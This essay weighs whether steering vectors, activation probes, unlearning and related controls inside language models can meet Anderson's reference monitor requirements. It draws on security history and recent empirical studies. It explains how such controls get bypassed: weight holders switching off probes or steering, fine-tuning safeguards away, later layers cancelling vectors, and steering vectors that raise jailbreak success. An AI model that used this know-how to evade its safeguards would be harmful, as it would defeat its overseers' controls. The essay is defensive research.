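# Can activation-level or weight-level safety controls meet reference monitor guarantees?

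## What does a reference monitor guarantee, and which AI safety controls are being compared with it?

In computer security, a reference monitor checks every access a program makes, whether to a file, a device or another program, against a list of what is authorised. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gave the idea its standard form and set three requirements for any working version. Whatever the monitor constrains must be unable to alter it, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely. A mechanism that meets all three supports the claim that no program on the machine can break the access rules, including programs that nobody has written yet.

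AI developers build safety controls that act inside a language model. Some push the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it answers, some check those numbers for signs of harm, and some retrain the model in advance so that it stops producing certain material. People try hard to get around these controls, and the 1972 requirements were meant for that situation. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the requirements to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, and concludes that rules written into a model's instructions satisfy none of them. The paper does not examine controls inside the model, which still need the same analysis.

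### The malicious user

In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, which it had mostly avoided until then. At a typical installation, every user held a clearance for the most secret item on the machine, and guards, locks and encrypted lines kept everyone else out. This was expensive, and often very little of the data was classified. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) reports that two Air Force commands estimated less than one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, yet protecting it took considerable effort across the whole system.

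Letting people with lower clearances, or none, use the computer creates a threat the report calls the malicious user. This person has a legitimate account, so locks and encrypted lines offer no protection. A user who can write programs can also use the computer to attack its own controls. The panel behind the report did not think it mattered whether such a user was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee.

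One way to test whether a system can withstand such an attacker is to hire people to attack it. Authorised teams, called tiger teams, were already doing this, and Anderson noted that every known attempt had succeeded. He also thought that a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) argued the point at greater length. Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed the study, took part in a series of these exercises, and in every one the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. New teams tended to find new holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and the repairs were likely to contain flaws. Testing every possible program was also impossible, since on a computer of any size it would take longer than the remaining life of the sun.

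A reference monitor requires every access to pass through one mechanism, so an evaluator can study that mechanism instead of guessing at attacks.

### Subjects, objects and authorised references

The report divides a computer system into subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can access something else, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access, such as data, a program, a printer or a region of memory. Subjects can be objects too, since one program can stop another. An authorised reference is a combination of subject, object and privilege (read, write, execute) that some outside authority has approved.

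An access matrix records these approvals, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A small military office might have this one:

| | War plan | Payroll file | Weather program | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning officer | read, write | none | execute | write |
| Pay clerk | none | read, write | none | write |
| Visiting contractor | none | none | execute | none |

M[s, o] is the entry in row s and column o. When subject s asks to perform operation r on object o, the reference monitor allows the request if r is in M[s, o] and refuses it otherwise. If a program that the contractor is running asks to read the war plan, the request fails because the entry is "none". This is true whether the contractor typed the request openly or hid it in something that looks like a weather forecast. The decision depends only on the subject, the object and the operation, so it doesn't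 require inferring the contractor's intent.

Anderson credits the idea to earlier work by Butler Lampson, by Graham and Denning, and by others. He distinguishes the reference monitor, a concept, from the reference validation mechanism, the hardware and software that carry out the checks. The three requirements apply to the mechanism.

### The three requirements

The mechanism must be tamper proof. Anderson's reason is that if someone can alter it, through a program or by hand, nobody can rely on its decisions, and a certificate of security for the system is worthless.

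A reference monitor must always be invoked, for the operating system as well as for ordinary users' programs. The report allows designers to suspend the check for some group of programs, but those programs then become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and open to complete analysis. Each exemption therefore enlarges what security engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy.

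Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. Because the mechanism provides the security, there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone establishes that the mechanism works correctly in all cases and that nothing bypasses it. According to the second volume, the tests should be exhaustive if necessary.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which overlap heavily with the Air Force requirements. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small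 and simple. They argue that normal use won't reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted path, because normal users don't try such paths. Finding the flaw requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if the mechanism is small.

Later engineers condensed the requirements into the acronym NEAT, which stands for non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005), a paper on military system design, uses it in this form. "Non-bypassable" and "always invoked" together cover a single requirement in the 1972 report.

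Schell describes a successful case, the security kernel, which is the part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. It typically consists of ten to twenty small routines that every other program has to call to reach any information. Its designers begin with a mathematical model of the access rules and prove that the model prevents compromise whatever the other programs do. An evaluator then only needs to confirm that the kernel implements the model correctly. If it does, bugs or even deliberately planted trap doors in the rest of the operating system cannot break the rules. This guarantee covers all possible programs, which could not be established by any number of failed attacks.

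### How GCOS III failed

The 1972 report tests its requirements on the HIS 635, a computer running the GCOS III operating system. The computer had a bounds register, a piece of hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Saltzer and Schroeder explain how this general kind of register works. It holds a base, the lowest memory address the program may use, and a bound, the number of locations available from there. With a base of 40,000 and a bound of 1,000, the hardware allows a request for address 40,500 and refuses one for address 52,000. The hardware makes this comparison on every memory reference, and within this limited role it is a genuine reference monitor.

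However, programs on the HIS 635 also had to call GCOS III to read input and write output. While handling these requests, GCOS III was in effect an extension of the user's program. But most of it ran in supervisor state with the bounds check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked.

Anderson argues that the operating system, GCOS III, did not itself qualify as a reference validation mechanism. GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. On tampering, he says only that a number of penetration exercises against GCOS III had succeeded. He adds that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

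According to Anderson, the designers suspended the check because the hardware had only two states, which made protection all or nothing. An operating system has to reach into a user's area of memory to deliver a service, and it also has to manage the memory of the whole machine. In most systems, a service routine could not tell which program had called it. Giving the operating system unrestricted access was the efficient choice, but it meant that a mistake anywhere in its more than 100,000 instructions could be a security hole.

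Schell describes what happened when people tried to repair GCOS. After a tiger team defeated the Pentagon's version, an organisation that handled intelligence data spent substantial effort fixing what was basically the same system, and was confident of the result. The team got round the fixes and could also reach classified information on other computers in the network. A third project made security a contract requirement, but the evaluators found flaws so deep that they judged the system beyond practical repair. The team also broke into Multics, a related system with the best security design it had met. After Honeywell corrected the reported flaws, the team got in again through a new one that the corrections had introduced. At one point the team planted a change of fewer than ten instructions among 100,000, and the manufacturer could not find it even when told that it existed and how it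 worked. That last case is probably the best argument for keeping a reference monitor small, because it shows how hard it is to find a change in a large body of code, even for people who know what they are looking for.

Anderson still thought that a secure query system was possible on a similar Honeywell machine, provided that users could only submit queries, not write programs, and could reach the data only through a proper check. The main remaining danger was a trap door planted by someone who had built or maintained the software. Restricting what users can do makes the problem easier, but the people who build the system still have to be trustworthy.

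### What the concept leaves out

Anderson lists several assumptions behind the reference monitor. The system must have correctly identified every user at all times. The machine, its storage and its terminals must be physically secure, the lines between users and the system must be separately protected, and the hardware must work. Even a monitor that applies the matrix perfectly will give the war plan to anyone who has stolen the planning officer's password.

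The reference monitor concept specifies where the power to enforce must sit and what properties the mechanism needs, but whoever writes the policy must supply the matrix. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which deals with authorising high-risk actions by AI systems, describes a reference monitor as parametrised by the policy it enforces. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) says there can be no absolute notion of a secure system, because security depends on the policy, just as an action can be legal in one country and illegal in another. A monitor can therefore enforce a bad policy flawlessly. The policy must still be precise enough to give an answer for each request, which was comparatively easy for the military of 1972, with its ranked clearances and classified files.

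*The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) describes further gaps that appeared when people built systems based on the 1972 report, which it calls seminal. Many functions needed exemption from the check. In one such system, KSOS, these included the software for printing and backing up files. The 1972 report had said that exempt programs must meet the same standard of assurance, but if the kernel's policy does not apply to them, it is unclear what anyone should be assuring. Programs could also leak secrets through the kernel's internal records without any unauthorised file access. Fixing that required an analysis of how information flows through the checking mechanism itself. Even with a clear policy and a small kernel, the guarantee covered only the kinds of access that the designers had defined.

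### Inside a language model

In recent work, Li and colleagues found faults in AI agents much like those of GCOS III. They took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, looked for each one in today's agents, and judged 65 to be missing. In tests on three coding agents, they found that access checks sat in individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could still go through another. They conclude that a defence has to be a reference monitor outside the model. They treat the model as the system's processor and leave its properties out of scope, but the controls below try to change those properties.

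A language model is, in essence, a very large formula for predicting text. Its weights are the numbers in that formula that training has set, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer uses its own weights to compute an adjustment and adds it to the list. If xₙ is the list for one token as it enters layer n, then

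xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ, Wₙ)

where Wₙ stands for the layer's weights and fₙ for its computation, which also draws on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its input, including those in the residual stream. Changing one word of a question changes the activations from that word onwards but does not affect the weights.

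Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Someone supplies examples of the output they want, and an algorithm calculates how to change each weight to make that output more likely. It changes the weights slightly, then repeats this many times. Fine-tuning usually needs only a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, so people other than the developer can afford it.

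### Five families of control

Two families of controls, activation steering and activation probes, work while the model is running. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations in the residual stream to make some behaviour, such as refusing a request, more or less likely. It doesn't change the weights. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether, for instance, the content is harmful. It only produces a score, so other software has to decide whether to block the answer.

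The other three controls change the weights before anyone uses the model. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful content move far from their original values, which is meant to disrupt the harmful answer. The training goal refers to activations, but the lasting change is in the weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or a capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, and it adds no check at run time. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard in place when someone later fine-tunes the model to remove it. Of the five controls, it is aimed most directly at people who can change the weights.

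### Three kinds of attacker

How much any of these controls can guarantee depends on what the attacker can access. In an appendix to the second volume of Anderson's Air Force study, panel member Clark Weissman ranks users in eight steps by how much of the machine they control, from a person who can only watch a display to one who can rewire the hardware. Vulnerability rises with each step. Near the top, where users can run code with the operating system's privileges, he describes the monitor software as "entirely defenseless".

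For language models, three levels of access cover most cases.

| Attacker | Chooses the input | Changes the weights | Controls the software that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only send text | yes | no | no |
| Can fine-tune through a provider | yes | indirectly, by supplying training examples | no |
| Holds the weights | yes | yes | yes |

An attacker who can only send text is in roughly the position of Weissman's "transaction" user, who can enter data, see the response and try again, but cannot program the machine. Weissman thought such users could still do harm, because the data they can enter is so varied, and selects among so many paths through the software, that it is hard to be sure none of those paths allows something it should not. This worry applies even more to a model that accepts any text.

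The attacker who fine-tunes through a provider uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own machines. The provider can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or test the model afterwards. It can also stop offering the service, as OpenAI is doing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The withdrawal removes one large route for this attacker, who can still use any other company that sells fine-tuning.

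An attacker who holds the weights may have stolen them or downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run and change. The attacker can fine-tune the model without supervision, or run a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's derivatives to search for an input or weight change that defeats a safeguard. The attacker also controls the software that runs the model, so a steering vector or probe that the developer shipped with it operates only if the attacker leaves it on.

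## What would the three requirements mean inside a neural network?

Most attempts to apply the reference monitor to AI put it outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes such a monitor between a model and its tools, and claims that it has all three of Anderson's properties. Every tool call goes through the monitor because there is no other route to the tools. The model cannot alter the monitor because it runs as a separate process, and engineers can analyse it because it consists of four layers of fixed rules.

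Those arguments don't apply to a control inside the model, because the control is part of the computation it is supposed to restrain. Computer security engineers faced this situation when they began inserting checks into untrusted programs.

### Checks inside the untrusted program

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way for large programs such as databases to run extensions written by outsiders. Hardware could keep an extension in its own area of memory, but switching between areas was slow. The paper's method lets the extension share memory with the main program and edits the extension's code so that it cannot write or jump outside its own part.

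They divided memory into segments, with all the addresses in a segment starting with the same digits. Suppose that addresses have six digits, that the first two identify the segment, and that the extension may write only to segment 41. Before each write whose destination can't be checked in advance, the editing tool inserts two instructions. The first erases the first two digits of the destination, and the second replaces them with 41. An attempt to write to 520077 then writes to 410077 instead. The extension can still damage its own data but not anyone else's, and this protection doesn't depend on detecting whether a write is malicious.

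An extension might jump straight to the write and skip the inserted instructions. To guard against this, the tool reserves a register, a small storage slot in the processor, that only the inserted code may change. Every risky write takes its destination from this register, which always holds a permitted address by the time a write can use it, so skipping the check can't send a write to a forbidden address. The extension also can't remove the checks from its own code, because code and data occupy separate segments and it can write only to the data segment.

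A separate program, the verifier, examines the edited code before it runs. Since the extension may jump to any instruction, the verifier can't assume that execution starts at the top. It finds each place where the code changes a reserved register and confirms that the register holds a valid address again before the code uses it. If it can't, it rejects the extension. Nobody has to trust the extension's author or the compiler that inserted the checks, and the result holds for every input. Running time increased by about 4% on average. *Native Client* later used software fault isolation to run untrusted programs in web browsers.

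*SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) extended the method from memory protection to other rules, such as "send no messages after reading a file". The SASI tool inserts code that records whether the program has read a file and halts the program if it then tries to send a message. This inserted code, called an inlined reference monitor, works only if the program cannot change the monitor's memory, bypass the inserted code, rewrite itself or load new code.

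The argument that no instruction can defeat the monitor is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose some instruction does, and take the first one. The check immediately before it is still intact, because nothing has defeated the monitor yet, so the check must have run and would have stopped the instruction. The proof assumes that the checks describe the program accurately, which in the version for Intel processors meant relying on how one compiler was known to generate code. That version of the tool also had about 5,000 lines of trusted code of its own.

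### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation. Such a monitor cannot observe the program's future steps or what the program would have done in a different run, so an enforceable rule must meet three conditions. Below, p(σ) means "run σ obeys the rule".

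- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they say that some definite bad event never happens. An example is "never write to this file." The rule "everyone who asks eventually gets access" is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still grant access. Neither is a ban on all information leaks, because whether one value reveals another depends on what the values would have been in other runs. The monitor must also be able to stop the bad event, so it can't enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds,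 because it can't stop time from passing.

The rule "never give harmful help" has no such definite event. An explanation of how a poison works could help a doctor or a murderer, and whether it causes harm depends on what the reader does after the run ends. A developer can make the rule enforceable in principle by replacing it with a fixed set of forbidden texts, since releasing one of those texts is a definite event. The monitor then has to decide whether each text is in the set.

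*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how much harder that decision can be for text than for a list of named actions. With named actions, a perfect monitor exists as long as it sees every action and can stop it. If a model can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can always tell the two apart. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as one that forbids exactly those programs that would perform a harmful action when run.

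This result does not prove that a probe must fail. Because real models have a maximum output length, a perfect filter for their outputs always exists in principle, although there may be no general method for finding it. The theorem also does not set a minimum average error. For "harmful help", the more immediate problem is that developers have no exact definition to give the monitor.

### Subjects, objects and references in a forward pass

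In Anderson's terms, the subject is most naturally the user, the object is some dangerous knowledge in the weights, and the reference is the model's use of that knowledge to compute an answer. A monitor can step in when a program opens a file because the program has to name the file. But a model doesn't issue a request for its knowledge of chemistry. That knowledge has no address in the weights, and many of the same weights also help produce harmless answers.

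Erlingsson and Schneider met a milder version of this problem. Intel machine code does not mark where one function calls another, so to apply a rule about function calls they had to search for instruction patterns that looked like calls, which they found awkward and error-prone. Java's compiled code keeps function names, so the rules were much easier to write. Activations are more like the Intel code. A developer can read every number, but none is labeled with its meaning, and a probe is a statistical attempt to supply that label.

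*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different event as the reference, the release of a response to the person who asked for it. The requester is the subject and the response is the object. *From Intent to Execution Grant* defines an execution boundary as the last point at which a system can deny an action before it has an outside effect, and for a chatbot, that point is release. Treating release as the reference is probably the best translation available. However, although the system runs detectors on the model's activations, it uses them only as evidence, and ordinary software around the network makes the decision to block.

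Controls that retrain the model fit the three requirements less well, because they intercept nothing at run time. Schneider excludes mechanisms that modify programs before they run from his analysis, noting that analysing them requires defining when the modified program is equivalent to the original, apart from halting forbidden runs. Software fault isolation changes a program in small, known ways, but retraining can change every weight and any answer, and developers can only sample the differences.

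### Translating the requirements

"Always invoked" means the check must run on every token the policy covers, before the user sees the text. In one respect this is easier than in ordinary software, because a standard forward pass goes through its layers in a fixed order without jumps. The user's text therefore cannot make it skip an operation built into a layer. But the software that serves the model can skip such an operation. Zhang and colleagues explain that serving engines save time by replaying recorded computations and reusing earlier results, and a detector may then not run at all.

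A probe is only partly tamper proof against someone who can only send text. That person cannot change the weights or the probe, but does influence the activations that the probe reads. Li and colleagues make a similar point about using a second model as a monitor, since the monitor still receives text that the agent controls. A network also has no reserved register, so nothing in the arithmetic of the residual stream stops a later layer from cancelling a steering vector added at an earlier one.

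The "verifiable" requirement is even harder to meet. A simple probe may contain only a few thousand numbers, few enough to inspect, but the meaning of its score depends on the billions of weights that produced its input. The verifier for software fault isolation only has to check that an extension's writes and jumps are confined, not what the extension computes. To show that a probe catches every case of the model giving harmful help, an evaluator would have to understand the model itself, which is a problem for formal verification.

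### Running on every token and deciding correctly

Zhang and colleagues distinguish whether the system applied the operator's policy as written, which they call mediation correctness, from whether the policy recognises harmful output, which they call policy effectiveness.

Mediation can fail even with a good detector. A server processes many users' requests together, and a request's place in the batch can change as others finish. If the software stores a detector's findings by place, it can apply them to the wrong person's answer. When the researchers removed the two features that prevent this, one policy released 878 responses that it had otherwise refused. With the features in place, no finding reached the wrong request in 37,488 test runs. The system also records whether each required check ran. In 416 tests where the researchers made a check fail, the user received only a fixed refusal.

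On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a policy using probes reduced the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 39.4% to 3.3%. It also raised wrongful refusals of safe requests from 0.8% to 3.1%. This policy decided once, after 64 tokens. Another policy decided after every token. It left 5.5% of responses harmful on HarmBench but did slightly better than the single check on another benchmark, so checking more often did not reliably produce better decisions.

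Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who tailor their requests to a particular detector, so the 3.3% is not an upper limit.

Monitors outside the model have the same gap when they rely on a learned judge. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system in which every tool call passes through a monitor in protected hardware, but some cases are decided by a language model whose accuracy has been tested, not proven. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) handles this by leaving such classifiers outside the trusted computing base. Its guarantee covers what the system does with a classifier's verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

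### Is this the wrong standard for statistical systems?

Holding a learned control to a standard from 1972 may seem unfair, because Anderson's panel had in mind machines that follow exact rules, and a model trained on examples will always make some mistakes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes building provable defences on such a component as "challenging—perhaps impossible". If it is impossible, every control in the model fails the standard, which then can't distinguish a useless control from a useful one, such as a filter that stops nine harmful answers in ten.

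The objection is right that failing the standard is no reason to discard a control. But the standard still shows which assurance is missing, which affects what a developer should do next. If a harmful answer got out because the check never ran, the serving software needs repair. That repair wouldn't help if the check ran and gave the wrong verdict.

The standard also covers deliberate attempts to cause a failure, which average accuracy measures poorly. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Amer and colleagues give a more general bound. If an attacker makes a fraction α of all requests, succeeds with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time,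 the expected loss per request is at least ασλ, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic.

### Four questions for every control

The requirements lead to four questions that apply to any of the five families of control.

1. What event does the control decide on?
2. Who can remove it?
3. Can the forbidden event happen while the control is running?
4. What can anyone prove about it?

The answer to the second depends on the attacker's access. The third question is separate from the others because a control can run every time and still decide wrongly. Software fault isolation and the probe policy on Qwen3-4B give quite different answers:

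| Question | Software fault isolation | Probe policy of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A write or jump by the extension | The release of a response |
| Who can remove it | Whoever controls the main program, but not the extension | Whoever runs the server, but not the user |
| Forbidden event while running | No, if the verifier and hardware work correctly | Yes, on 3.3% of HarmBench requests |
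| What anyone can prove | No run writes or jumps outside the permitted segments, except through approved entry points | No bound on harmful releases; records show whether the checks ran, and tests estimate their accuracy |

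## Does activation steering enforce a rule every time?

The software that runs a model can add a steering vector at every token, whatever the user types. Like the probe policy of Zhang and colleagues, however, steering can run every time and still fail because of how developers make and apply the vector.

### Making and applying the vector

In the most common method, contrastive activation addition, a developer collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't. The developer runs the model on each question with each answer attached and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

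v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so v should point from "behaviour absent" to "behaviour present". While the model runs, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 3.5). Real vectors are much longer, but the operation is no more complicated than this.

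Steering shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, but the activations differ before the shift. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses a request whenever some weighted sum of its activations is above zero, and that steering raises this sum by 2. The model then refuses a harmful request that starts at −1, because it ends at 1, but answers one that starts at −5, because it ends at −3. It also refuses a harmless request that starts at −1. A larger α would make the model refuse the second harmful request, but also many more harmless ones.

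*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) deals with the harmless requests by making steering depend on the input. The developer makes a second vector for the kind of request that should trigger steering, and the software adds v only if the similarity between that vector and the current activations falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings, and the model may refuse inconsistently even when the condition correctly triggers steering. The condition is in effect an activation probe, so the control now depends on both the probe and the vector being right.

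### Reliability across behaviours

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, checked whether steering works on each input, not just on average. For many inputs, steering produced the opposite of the intended change. According to the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this happens partly because models prefer certain answer labels, such as A over B, even when the training data balance them.

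Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. They measured whether steering raised or lowered the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. The average preference rose for all seven ways of writing the training prompts that they tried. But the preference fell on about a third of individual questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A preference can fall without changing the final answer, so these figures overstate the number of visible failures.

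Steering worked best where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations barely overlapped. When the differences point in many different directions, their average represents few of them. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between the size of the gap between the two groups and steering success across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The two results may still be compatible, because Braun and colleagues measured the gap relative to the spread within each group.

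In Bas and Novak's tests, how well steering worked also depended on the kind of behaviour. Steering slightly beat a plain instruction for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. It did much worse than the instruction at imitating public figures, 51.4 against 89.1, perhaps because that requires facts about the person, not just a change of manner. The average relevance of the answers to the question fell to 44 with steering, compared with 79 or more for instructions.

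Choosing α is also difficult. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, ranging from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring peer. They generated 1.4 million responses at many strengths. Responses left the concept out when steering was too weak and became incoherent when it was too strong, so only strengths in between worked. Over all strengths, 11% to 23% of responses answered the question and showed the concept, depending on the model and method. These figures include strengths nobody would choose, so a tuned vector does better. However, the strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts, so a developer who fixes α in advance will have the wrong value for some requests.

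*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering with α chosen once for each method and then held fixed. For refusal, it reported results for two steering methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the test of control, which required a high score, a clear improvement and stable results at the same time. Only one kept enough of its effect when the researchers changed the framing or format of the questions. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one change of text format cut the average probability of the target answer from 0.77 to 0.51, while some changes of framing raised it on other models. Small models may fail to read text in an unusual format, so the test probably exaggerates how fragile steering itself is.

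Newer methods haven't removed the problem. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a generated prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere, for example to fluency, general ability or safety. The steering effect often persisted when the prompts were in languages other than English, although the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

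Prompting is a weak baseline, since written instructions meet none of Anderson's three requirements. Steering does have one security advantage over prompting that these comparisons don't measure, because a user can argue against a written instruction but can't edit the vector by typing.

### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector can also change behaviour that its developer did not mean to change. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none explicitly about refusal, and sent the models harmful requests, either alone or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the vector, steering raised the share of requests that a model complied with by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered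 it by as much as 50.

A steering vector's direction predicted its effect on compliance with harmful requests much better than the meaning of its trait did. Steering towards coordination with other AIs, for instance, made models comply less often. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones. They then measured the cosine between each steering vector and this direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors that pointed away from refusal raised compliance, and those that pointed towards it lowered compliance. The researchers tested one of the vectors that pointed towards refusal on harmless questions, and it also caused more false refusals. Under one template, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in compliance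 between vectors in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

The same difference in direction had more effect in larger models. Under that template, lowering the cosine by 0.1 added about 13 percentage points of compliance per unit of α on Qwen2.5-7B and about 19 on Qwen2.5-32B. The average size of the change, counting rises and falls alike, was less regular:

| Qwen2.5 model | Request alone | First template | Second template |
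|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 7B | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 14B | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| 32B | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

The effect grew with model size when there was an attack for steering to amplify, and it peaked at 14B under the first template. Four sizes of one model family are too few to predict the effect in a frontier model.

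Other groups found similar damage from vectors with a practical use. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines vectors that make a model more willing to answer harmless questions, or better at producing JSON, a structured data format. Both made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The proposed explanation is that they make the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to reduce unnecessary refusals and invented facts. The steering worked and passed ordinary checks for side effects, but safety did not hold up on inputs that differed from those the developers had used.

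Li and colleagues tried to repair their vectors by removing the part that lay along the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v − (v·r)r

where v·r measures how far v extends along r. This reduced the average change in compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The researchers give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is one, or later layers may rebuild the component that the repair took out. The second is possible because a network has no reserved register.

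Li and Kasneci, who also co-wrote the audit, later found a better repair. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), they used the same formula but searched for the best r instead of computing it from harmful and harmless prompts. Their algorithm searches for the direction whose removal most restores refusals on harmful prompts, subject to two limits. The repaired vector must keep the model's output close to its output with the original vector on prompts about the intended behaviour, and it must not raise refusals on harmless prompts. Whenever the search exceeds a limit, the algorithm gives that limit more weight. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best direction or to meet both limits exactly.

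They tested three models, three steered behaviours and seven conditions. One condition used harmful requests alone, and the other six each used a different kind of jailbreak. The search had used only three of those six kinds. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
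| Original minus refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Original minus learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average. They raised false refusals on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. When the researchers dropped both limits in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by about 50 points.

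This is good evidence that the damage is avoidable, at least for these behaviours, which the researchers picked because they were the easiest to steer. But steering is still not an enforcement mechanism, because Qwen2.5-7B complied with 29.5% of harmful requests after the repair in the worst combination of behaviour and attack.

### BarrierSteer and the learned safe set

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, the closest any steering method has come so far to having a proof. It borrows the control barrier function from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines within set limits. A barrier function b assigns a number b(h) to every state h of a system, and the safe set is all the states where b(h) ≥ 0. For a robot near a wall, b could be the distance to the wall minus one metre. Nobody can write such a formula for harmful text, so the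 researchers train small neural networks to compute b.

They run the model on harmful requests and use an automated classifier to label each response safe or unsafe. They then collect the activations at layer 20 for every token and give each one the label of its whole response, so even an innocuous first word of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe. Training pushes every barrier to zero or above on safe activations and at least one barrier below zero on unsafe ones.

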